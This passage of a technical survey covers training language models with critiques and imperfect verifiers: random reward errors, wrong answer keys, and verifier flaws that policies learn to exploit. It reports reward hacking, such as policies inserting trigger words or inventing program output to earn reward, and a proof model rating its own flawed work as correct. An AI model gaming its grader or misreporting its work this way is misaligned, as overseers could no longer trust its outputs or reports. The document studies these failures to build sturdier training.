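A full solution can be worse feedback than a critique, even though it contains more information. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews methods like SDPO for mathematical reasoning, including some that show the rescoring model a reference solution. A model that already has the solution rarely needs words like "wait" and "maybe", so rescoring lowers their probability. The policy then loses the habit of reconsidering, which it needs when it has no solution to read. Robert and Qader cite experiments in which such training reduced the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 17% (relative), although it helped models that don't reason at length.

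The policy can also become less varied. In another experiment they cite, self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single try from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 tries fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. Hübotter and colleagues present SDPO's shorter answers as a gain in efficiency, and accuracy rose in their tests, but a single-try score can't show whether the policy has also stopped finding rarer solutions.

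Robert and Qader report a direct comparison by Kara and Ersoy, whose critic copies the correct steps of an attempt word for word and rewrites only the wrong ones. If the only mistake is a 41 that should be 39, the critique changes only that number. Training with these critiques beat training with reference solutions by 5.27 points and GRPO by 16.11 points. The critiques changed token probabilities only where the attempt had gone wrong, while reference solutions changed them at every token, including correct ones, because they were worded differently or solved the problem another way.

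In another comparison, a larger model taught a smaller one. The score on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, was 63.0% when the teacher saw no extra information, 59.5% when it saw only the final answer, and 71.3% when it saw hints for each step. The most useful feedback seems to explain how to correct the work without giving away the whole result.

Robert and Qader also cite evidence that this kind of training helps mainly on failed attempts. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) accordingly uses GRPO for correct attempts and SDPO for incorrect ones that have feedback.

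### Asking for a response that would earn praise

Luo and colleagues treat a critique as part of the instructions. They collect responses and critiques, place each critique before the question that prompted the response, and train the model to write that response. The result is a policy that produces a response $o$ to a question $x$ given the critique $c$ it should receive:

$$\pi_\theta(o \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, o)$$

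Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $p(c \mid x, o)$ is the probability that the critic would write $c$ about the response. Suppose the original model gives a clumsy solution 90% of the time and an elegant one 10% of the time. The critic writes "correct and clear" about 10% of the clumsy solutions and 90% of the elegant ones. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.09 for both kinds of solution, so a policy asked for a response that is "correct and clear" should give the elegant solution half the time.

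This training works on any critique, including mixed ones. A response criticised for unnecessary code becomes an example of what to write when the prompt contains that criticism. After this stage, Luo and colleagues prompt the policy with favourable critiques, collect new critiques of its responses, and train on the responses paired with their new critiques. If a response meant to earn praise is criticised instead, the policy learns to associate it with that criticism.

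With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and critiques from GPT-5 nano, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage and to 38.7% after the second. GRPO, using scores from the same critic, reached 38.4%. The policy had learned to use the critique in its prompt. After the first stage, it solved 68.5% of MATH500 problems when the prompt contained a fully positive critique and 17.1% when the critique was fully negative.

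GPT-5 nano scored the final policy lower than the GRPO policy, although the two were about equally accurate. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that their method is less prone to reward hacking, which is plausible because it doesn't maximise the critic's score. However, the method still uses some numerical scores. The researchers used correctness to choose a right and a wrong response to each question for the first stage, and GPT-5 nano's scores to pick the favourable critiques.

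Praising responses for being concise also created a feedback loop. Short responses earned favourable critiques, and training on them made later responses even shorter, and training became unstable. Removing critiques that mentioned length fixed the problem.

### Invented bugs

These methods work better if the critiques are true, but language models have long written false ones. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model, to review code for the people who rated ChatGPT's answers (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code and then ranked critiques of it. Because they knew where the bugs were, they could easily tell whether a critique had found them. A reward model trained on their rankings supplied the reward for training CriticGPT.

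CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than paid reviewers, who took about 50 minutes per task. But it also invented bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than they did. A critique with more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also a false one. Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's comments invented fewer bugs than the model alone and caught about as many real ones.

McAleese and colleagues could adjust how many claims the critic made, but they didn't know which setting would lead to the best policy. Finding out would have required a separate RLHF run for each setting, which was too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would produce better training data, but acknowledged that consistent biases in the critiques might make the data worse.

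### Grading the reasons as well as the score

False criticism is harder to catch when no person reads it before it affects training. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into this problem when they trained a language model to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. The grader lists the faults it finds and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Its reward was at first

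$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}}, \qquad R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

where $s'$ is the grader's score, $s$ is an expert's score, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise.

The reward doesn't depend on whether the faults the grader identifies are real. Suppose an expert scores a proof 0.5 because it skips a case. A grader that also gives 0.5, but cites a nonexistent error in a correct step, earns the full reward of 1. Training would then reinforce the false criticism along with the score.

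Shao and colleagues therefore had experts score the grader's written analyses, and trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to do the same. It checks whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score. Its own score, $R_{\text{meta}}$, becomes a third factor in the grader's reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

If the meta-verifier gives the analysis with the imaginary error a 0, the grader's reward is now 0 too. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier measured this improvement itself, so some of the rise may come from analyses that appeal to it without being more accurate. (StepFun's MetaRM checks a judge's reasons in a similar way.)

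Next, the grader supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. When asked to assess its own work, this model tended to call a proof correct even if the grader could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded it for an honest self-assessment as well:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

$R_Y$ is the grader's score for the proof. $R_Z$ is high if the model's score for its own proof matches the grader's and its analysis is sound. If the format is right and the meta-verifier gives the analysis full marks, the rewards are:

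| Grader's score | Model's score for its own proof | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Admitting a flaw pays better than hiding it, and fixing it pays best.

### Keeping the grader ahead of the policy

A grader is useful only while it can detect the mistakes the policy makes. The *generation-verification gap* is the margin by which a model is better at checking solutions than at producing them. As the policy improves, its mistakes become subtler, and the grader needs new training examples to keep up. Experts find these increasingly slow to label, so Shao and colleagues automated the work:

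1. The grader analyses each new proof several times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault, also several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If enough valid analyses give the proof the lowest score that any analysis gave it, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis reports a confirmed fault, the label is 1. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to experts.

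The procedure relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. If each analysis had an independent 10% chance of detecting a flaw, at least one of 20 analyses would detect it 88% of the time. Analyses by one model aren't independent, though, so they could all miss a kind of flaw that the model doesn't detect. In the last two rounds of training, the automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements but don't give a figure.

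The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit for a fifth. Both results were good enough for a gold medal. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Human experts marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the grader's scores.

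The results depend on a lot of computation at test time. The model started with 64 proofs of each problem and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 checks. Shao and colleagues didn't train a comparison model without the meta-verifier, so it's unclear how much of the success came from checking the grader's reasons.

### Accepting a proof only if eight checks agree

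Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, did compare the two kinds of reward for a grader. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to grade university-level proofs, first with a reward for the verdict alone and then with one that also depended on the explanation. Another language model compared each explanation with an expert's. They then made further changes and tested each version on 94 held-out proofs:

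| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the verdict and explanation | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| More expert-labelled proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| Repaired proofs added as valid examples | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| All eight checks must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 63.2% | 80.0% |

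Rewarding the explanation helped a little, though with so few proofs the difference could be chance. Adding valid examples helped much more, because the expert-labelled proofs were mostly invalid and had made the grader reject too much.

The last change to the grader is a rule that accepts a proof only if eight separate checks all accept it. If the checks were independent, the share of valid proofs accepted would have fallen from 81.4% to about 19% ($0.814^8 \approx 0.19$). It fell by only two points, so repeated checks of the same proof must usually agree. This agreement also limits how many more invalid proofs the rule can reject. The share of invalid proofs accepted fell from 23% to 15%, and most of those still accepted presumably contain flaws that the grader misses nearly every time.

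The rule suits a reward for proof writing, where accepting a bad proof is usually worse than rejecting a good one. Kong and colleagues used it only to score a benchmark, so its effect on a policy during training is unknown.

They also tested other models on 888 expert-annotated proofs. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs but gave an adequate explanation for only 55.1% of the invalid proofs, so about a quarter of its correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete reason.

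Models that were good at writing proofs weren't always good at checking them. On problems used for both tasks, models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more invalid ones (a rank correlation of 0.78). But their overall accuracy as graders was only weakly related to their proof writing (0.21), partly because some strong models were too strict. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them over trivial matters such as standard omissions or notation. Replacing a grader with one that writes better proofs may therefore just replace false positives with false negatives.

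### When the critique is wrong

A false critique does less harm when the training method has another way to check the result. Song and colleagues' method of training on revisions has one, because it rewards each revision separately. If a false critique leads the policy to spoil a right answer, the revision scores zero, which is below the average score of the first attempts, so training discourages it. This protection depends on how accurate the reward is, and for creative writing the reward comes from another language model.

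SDPO has no such check, since its advantages come entirely from the feedback. In the Python function example, the question asked for all numbers from 1 to n, so the original answer was right on the usual reading. The comment "Don't include n" still made the correct ending less probable. The update would have been the same if a judge had written that comment by mistake.

Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not learn from misleading feedback, but they didn't test this. They did try mixing SDPO's advantages with GRPO's, which makes the reward part of the training signal again. This helped a 0.6-billion-parameter model but slightly hurt an 8-billion-parameter one. The mix might be worth that slight loss when feedback is unreliable, but the feedback in this test came from running code.

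Irrelevant feedback seems to do little damage. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses a user's next message as the feedback for SDPO. When the message was unrelated to the previous answer, the advantages were close to zero. A false complaint about the answer is more dangerous because it concerns the tokens the policy wrote.

Luo and colleagues' method needs critiques that are accurate but not necessarily detailed. If the critic calls a wrong solution correct, the policy learns to write wrong solutions when asked for correct ones. In one test, accuracy was 32.8% with casual comments like those of ordinary users and 35.3% with comments in the style of a professional reviewer. The casual comments were vaguer but not deliberately false.

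Tayal and colleagues note that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the answer, which is another problem for a policy that writes its own critiques. Error messages and test results avoid this problem, but the model can still misjudge what caused the error.

The main experiments with these methods didn't vary the share of false critiques, so it's unclear how many a policy can tolerate. Hübotter and colleagues also leave open-ended writing to future work. Feedback on such writing would usually come from a judge, and no program could check whether its criticisms were true.

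## What random errors in the reward do to training

An error in the reward is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the attempt is right. A verifier that rejected each right answer with probability 1/5 would make random errors, while one that rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2" makes systematic errors. Real verifiers' errors aren't purely random, but random errors are the easiest to analyse, and the analysis gives a minimum standard for a verifier.

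### From error rates to the direction of learning

Rad and colleagues work out how random errors change GRPO's updates. Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, and the verifier has a false-positive rate of $f_+$ and a false-negative rate of $f_-$. A right attempt then earns an average reward of $1-f_-$, and a wrong one earns $f_+$. The difference between them is Youden's index:

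$$J = 1 - f_- - f_+$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean from every reward, which leaves this difference unchanged, and then divides by the standard deviation. The share of attempts that earn a reward is $q = f_+ + Jp$, so the standard deviation in a large group is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. On average, the advantage of a right attempt therefore exceeds that of a wrong one by

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

The denominator is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of learning. Training makes right attempts more probable when $J$ is positive and wrong attempts more probable when it is negative. When $J$ is zero, right and wrong attempts have the same average advantage and the policy only drifts.

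A verifier with a 10% false positive rate and a 20% false negative rate has $J = 1 - 0.1 - 0.2 = 0.7$. If half the attempts are right, 45% of attempts earn a reward, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.497, and the average rewards of right and wrong attempts differ by 1.41 standard deviations. With a perfect verifier they would differ by 2, so the policy learns at about 70% of the normal speed.

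The same error rates shrink the gap more on harder problems. If the policy solves a problem only 5% of the time, the gap falls from 4.59 to 2.05, which is 45% of its normal size. Most rewards on such a problem are false positives, which raise the standard deviation that divides $J$.

To follow the policy over time, Rad and colleagues combine the gap with the update rule. If there is one way to be right and one way to be wrong, the chance of success changes at the rate

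$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\;p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Any positive $J$ eventually takes $p$ to 1 (unless it starts at 0), so random errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

This result assumes large groups, small steps, unlimited training time, and that an update on one problem doesn't affect the others. Clipping makes little difference under these conditions, but with a KL penalty, training settles where the pull towards the reference model balances the push from the reward. A smaller $J$ weakens that push, so the policy settles at a lower accuracy, which longer training doesn't raise.

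### Flipping the results of unit tests

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversing the unit tests' verdicts. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps, without a KL penalty. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the held-out problems.

| False positives | False negatives | $J$ | Problems solved after training |
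| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |

The direction of learning matches the sign of $J$ in every row. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would have caught up, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open. Even if they would have, slower learning means lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

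The two settings with $J = 0.3$ differ by 1.4 points, so false positives do more harm than false negatives here. Rad and colleagues link this to how quickly the last mistakes disappear late in training, but by their own formula this happens faster without false negatives, which would favour the setting that did worse. The gap early in training is a more likely explanation. On a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, the gap with large groups is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. In groups of eight, as in the experiment, these figures fall to about 0.75 and 0.60, because most groups in the false-negative setting contain no reward. By the same formula, false negatives should do more harm than false positives on problems that the policy usually solves.

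### Flipping the reward for whole problems

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with PPO on 57,000 maths problems and reversed the reward for every attempt at a randomly chosen share of them. The model started at about 5% on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. It peaked at 75.85% without reversals and at 72.02% when they reversed the rewards on 40% of the problems, which gives $J = 1 - 2 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ on average. Training failed when they reversed the rewards on half of the problems, which makes $J$ zero.

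Most of the improvement didn't require correct rewards, so this tolerance is less remarkable than it seems. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases such as "first, I need to". Its score peaked at 70.21%. After that, its responses became so long that many were cut off before the final answer. Rewarding correct answers instead raised the peak by less than 6 points, and reversing 40% of the rewards eliminated almost 4 of those points. The comparison is rough because all of these are peak scores.

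Other models tolerate fewer reward errors. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of the rewards were reversed. $J$ was still 0.4, so the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning ability, which the theory doesn't include.

Lv and colleagues reversed whole problems because they expected errors on single attempts to matter even less. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared the two and found the opposite. They trained two models with GRPO on 374 MBPP tasks, with 16 attempts per group. The reward was the share of tests passed, and each kind of error occurred with a probability of 10%. These are the final rewards on 90 validation tasks, measured with the correct test results:

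| What the error reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All tests for the whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests for one attempt | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test for one attempt | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Most of the noisy settings were run only once or twice, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. But for both models, errors on single attempts did more harm than errors shared by the group.

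Part of the reason is that reversing every reward in a group reverses every advantage. In a group with two right attempts out of eight, the advantages change from +1.73 and −0.58 to −1.73 and +0.58. If this happens to 10% of groups, the average advantage keeps its direction and shrinks to 80% of its normal size (90% minus 10%). Reversing 10% of individual rewards also gives $J = 0.8$, but it changes the standard deviation as well. On a problem that the policy solves 90% of the time, with a reward of 0 or 1, the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong attempts falls to 62% of its normal size.

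Errors on single attempts also create updates where there should be none. A group of 16 correct attempts normally produces no update because the rewards are all equal, and they stay equal if every one is reversed. But if each reward independently has a 10% chance of being reversed, there is an 81% chance that at least one will be, and the optimiser then makes a correct attempt less likely. Such groups are probably common late in training, when the policies pass nearly 90% of the tests.

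Plesner and colleagues also varied how often they reversed whole groups for Qwen3 8B. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the reward stayed within 0.01 of the error-free runs up to an error rate of 20%, and within about 0.02 at 30%, though the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. At 40%, the best reward fell from 0.900 to 0.817. At 50%, it was 0.599, still above the untrained model's 0.487. Some of that improvement probably came from a penalty for failing to produce a code block. The errors never reversed this penalty, so the model could learn the required format even when the test results carried no information.

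Their experiment can't show whether false positives harm training more than false negatives do, although they also varied the two rates separately. In that test, a false negative set every reward in the group to 0 and a false positive set every reward to 1. Either way, all the attempts had the same reward, so the group produced no update, and swapping the two error rates made no difference to the training signal.

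### When noise lowers the final accuracy

Random errors can cause much larger losses. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, in *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2026), in which randomly reversing rewards lowered final accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. These runs had a fixed length, a KL penalty and no clipping. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the accuracy of a noisy run by about 6 points, so the training setup probably caused part of the loss.

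The losses are consistent with Rad and colleagues' theory, which predicts full recovery only with unlimited training and no KL penalty, but they show that a positive $J$ guarantees little in practice. A developer who can run only a few thousand training steps, or who wants to keep the policy close to the original model, may never reach the accuracy that a better verifier would have given.

### The model's own mistakes as labels

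A wrong entry in an answer key causes a different kind of error, because it leads to the same wrong verdicts every time the policy sees the problem. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studied such errors using labels from *Spurious Rewards* (Rulin Shao and colleagues, 2025), which were wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given to maths problems. *Spurious Rewards* had found that the same model trained on these labels came within 5 points of one trained on correct answers.

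Many of the labels turned out to be right. The original answer key listed only one of several valid answers for some problems, and the checker had rejected equivalent forms for others. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to find all the valid answers, had GPT-5 compare them with the labels, and checked samples by hand. They excluded 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems with GRPO. When every label was wrong, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 points lower on AIME problems and 8.5 points lower on AMC problems than after training on correct labels. These results were no better than those from rewarding the model just for putting an answer in a box. The average drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

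Youden's index, $J$, for a single problem helps to explain this. Suppose the policy gives the right answer 30% of the time, one popular wrong answer 40% of the time, and other wrong answers 30% of the time. If the label is the popular wrong answer, the verifier accepts none of the right attempts and four-sevenths of the wrong ones, so $J$ is −0.57. Training then moves the policy towards that wrong answer each time the problem comes up.

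The training logs fit this explanation. The model earned 149% more reward on the wrong labels than on the correct ones, because it already tended to give those wrong answers. Its entropy was 9% lower on average, so it explored less. Given several tries at each problem, it solved fewer than the untrained model.

By this reasoning, labels that the model would rarely produce should do less harm, because almost no attempt would match them and $J$ would be close to zero. Yet when Zhu and Kang replaced the labels with random ones, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. One possible reason is that a single chance match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87, however the model reached that answer, but Zhu and Kang didn't test this.

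Human mistakes in an answer key can do similar damage. Zhu and Kang examined 600 tasks from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models trained on the original tasks scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones. The usual methods of adjusting for known error rates, which assume the errors are random, didn't reliably help on either the maths problems or BIRD.

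Zhu and Kang object that Lv and colleagues' random reversals are unrealistic because a rule-based verifier always gives the same verdict on the same attempt. The criticism is fair, but the two papers' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Reversing 40% of the rewards lowered Lv and colleagues' MATH-500 score by almost 4 points. When half of the labels were wrong, Zhu and Kang's models scored a little over 3 points lower on the same benchmark. The models and algorithms differ, so these results don't show that the two kinds of error are equally harmful, but they suggest that the papers disagree partly about whether training that loses 3 or 4 points counts as robust.

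### Are errors within a group independent?

Errors shared by a group affect the advantages differently from errors on single attempts. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* reports an overall correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group, based on 24,998 groups of attempts by a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The correlation varied widely with the form of the answer. It was 0.69 for answers with square roots and 0.47 for fractions, but only 0.09 for answers with stray spaces and about zero for answers with units written as text. In a partial test of a 7-billion-parameter model, the overall correlation was 0.66.

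These figures could arise because some problems cause more errors than others, even if one error in a group doesn't make another more likely. Suppose a checker never errs on half of the problems and errs independently on each attempt at the other half with a probability of 50%. The errors within any one group are then independent, but the correlation across all groups is 0.33. The paper acknowledges this but doesn't separate the two effects.

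Shared errors seemed fairly harmless when Plesner and colleagues drew new ones each time the policy saw a problem. But a checker that can't parse an answer key fails in the same way every time, so later encounters with the problem don't correct the damage. If it rejects every attempt in the group, the policy never learns from that problem.

### The dispute over random rewards

If the reward is completely random, $J$ is zero and the policy shouldn't improve. But *Spurious Rewards* reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained on random rewards, compared with 29.1 for correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations.

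Rulin Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach an upper limit of 1.08, because no probability exceeds 1, while a rare token reaches its limit easily. Clipping therefore blocks more of the random increases for rare tokens, and the policy shifts towards what it already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in a code-like style, which helps it with maths. This would explain why models without that habit don't benefit, but not why a useful habit would stop helping on AIME 2025.

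Wu and colleagues argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) that Qwen had seen the benchmark during its original training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark the models couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Memorisation explains the poor results on newer problems, but not how a random reward would bring out memorised answers or why some models from other families also improved.

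Peter Chen and colleagues report those gains in other model families in *Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2026). They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a learning signal, and argue that the gains depend instead on how strong the model is to begin with. Strength alone doesn't explain why the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, since a strong model should be able to use better reasoning on new problems too.

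The studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, so Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. The answer affects how far to trust other results on noisy rewards, because of the 46 studies in their survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Lv and colleagues' main result comes from a Qwen model tested on MATH-500, where even a random reward can appear to work. Rad and colleagues also used a Qwen model, but on programming problems, where a random reward added only 0.6 points.

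## Errors the model learns to trigger

Random errors affect the same share of attempts throughout training, whatever the policy writes. A systematic false positive depends on something in the attempt, such as a particular word, and training makes that word more common. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer, and also any wrong answer that contains the word "Certainly". If 2% of wrong attempts contain it before training, the false-positive rate is 2% and Youden's index, $J$, is 0.98, close to the perfect score of 1. But wrong attempts earn the reward only if they contain the word, so the policy learns to use it more often. Once every attempt contains it, the false-positive rate is 100%, $J$ is zero, and the rewards no longer depend on the answers.

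Researchers knew about this kind of failure before RLVR. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) showed that when RLHF policies were trained against learned reward models, the true score first rose and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising. Many expected rewards based on checked answers to be safer. Gupta and Joshi note that the PRIME paper calls exact answer matching unhackable.

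### Planting errors in an arithmetic task

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added known errors to a verifier and studied how they affected training. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the exact answer, so the researchers could always tell whether a model's answer was correct. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo3 model for 500 steps, with four attempts at each of 64 new problems per step. They used a variant of GRPO and set the difficulty so that accuracy started at about 20% and reached about 90% with a perfect verifier.

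Each run used a verifier with one kind of error. Some verifiers reversed a fixed share of verdicts at random. Others rejected correct answers written with a common LaTeX bracket, accepted wrong answers that were close to the correct one, or accepted any answer containing a chosen word.

Egashira and colleagues distinguish four courses that training can take. In the ideal course, the verifier is effectively perfect. In a delayed run, accuracy lags behind the ideal but ends up at a similar level. A run reaches a plateau if accuracy rises and then levels off too early, and it collapses if accuracy eventually falls. The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems after training:

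| The verifier's error | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B | Course |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (Untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% | – |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delayed |
| Rejects half of the right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delayed |
| Rejects right answers with the LaTeX bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delayed |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
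| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

OLMo's 80.0% is 13.5 points below the ideal run, so "delayed" understates the shortfall. Still, accepting half of all wrong answers at random did far less harm than accepting wrong answers that contained a particular word.

The plateaus also represent less improvement than they appear to. The untrained Qwen model scored 53.3% with less random sampling, and the run with "Certainly" finished only 11 points higher. The model from that run hadn't lost the ability to solve the problems, however. Given 16 tries at each, it solved 90% at least once, compared with 91% after ideal training. The policy that learned to write "python" solved only 4%.

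The same four courses appeared with other random seeds, two other training algorithms and, in a shorter test, a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But all these runs used the same arithmetic task, and a real verifier probably has several errors at once.

### Why "python" did more harm than "Certainly"

Both words earned the same reward, but the two policies answered differently. The policy trained on "Certainly" opened with the word, then worked through the sum as usual. The policy trained on "python" wrote a short program, which it couldn't run, and made up the output.

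This can discourage the model from working through the sum, even when doing so sometimes gives the right answer. Suppose that in a group of four attempts, one uses the made-up program and is wrong, while the other three work through the sum and one of them is right. The verifier accepts the program and the right answer, so those two attempts each get a reward of 1 and an advantage of +1. The other two each get a reward of 0 and an advantage of −1. The average advantage for working through the sum is therefore −0.33, so training discourages it.

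In this group, the verifier accepts the only right attempt and one of the three wrong ones, so $J = 0.67$. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts improvement whenever $J$ is positive, and $J$ can never be negative for a verifier that accepts every right answer. Yet the "python" runs ended with almost zero accuracy. The theory assumes that every wrong attempt is equally likely to be accepted, but here the policy can shift to a style of answer that the verifier always accepts.

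To measure the difference between the two words, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{A^{*}_1 + A^{*}_2 + \dots + A^{*}_n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of attempts that contain the trigger, and $A^{*}_i$ is the advantage the $i$-th of them would have under the oracle. In the group of four, the oracle's rewards would be 0, 1, 0 and 0, so the attempt with "python" would have an advantage of −0.58. If the trigger had been in the correct attempt instead, that attempt's advantage would have been +1.73. Averaged over many groups, $C(t)$ is positive if attempts with the trigger tend to be better than the others in their group and negative if they tend to be worse.

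They then rewarded 51 different three-word phrases, one per training run. Before training, they estimated each phrase's frequency and conditional advantage from 9,216 attempts by the untrained OLMo model. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of attempts before training | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
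| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau, even if they were fairly rare at first, because normal training made them more common along with the right answers. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common at the start, but tended to disappear if they were rare. The policy rewarded for "Reason step by", which is part of the prompt, learned to repeat the prompt over and over.

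Attempts containing "let me verify" always earned the full reward, yet the phrase died out. It probably lost out to correct attempts, which earned the same reward and were nearly three times as common at the start (16% against 5.9%), so training reinforced them more often. For "reason step by", attempts containing the phrase and correct attempts were almost equally common at the start.

Predicting the outcome requires both quantities. Gupta and Joshi describe the loss of accuracy as following the product of the two, but the product doesn't rank even these four phrases correctly. The experiment also provides little evidence about very rare triggers, because Egashira and colleagues chose only phrases found in 5% to 15% of attempts. A developer can calculate the conditional advantage only for a trigger they already suspect.

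Even so, it fits the results from the planted rubric biases, where the policy generally exploited features faster when good answers also had them.

### Near misses

In the runs that accepted answers within 10% of the correct value, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. After that, almost every attempt earned the reward, so training did little to push the policy from approximate answers to exact ones.

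Egashira and colleagues then halved the range, so that the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer. This verifier made strictly fewer errors before training, but training with it led to lower accuracy, especially for OLMo. The policy probably learned from the one-sided reward to aim too high or too low.

An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model did even worse with near misses. Its accuracy collapsed at every tolerance tested except 0.01%, where it reached a plateau. Xin found the same tolerance in a common maths checker. However, sums with several decimal places are an unusually hard case, and near misses are less likely on most problems in maths datasets.

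### Whether the policy can reach the trigger

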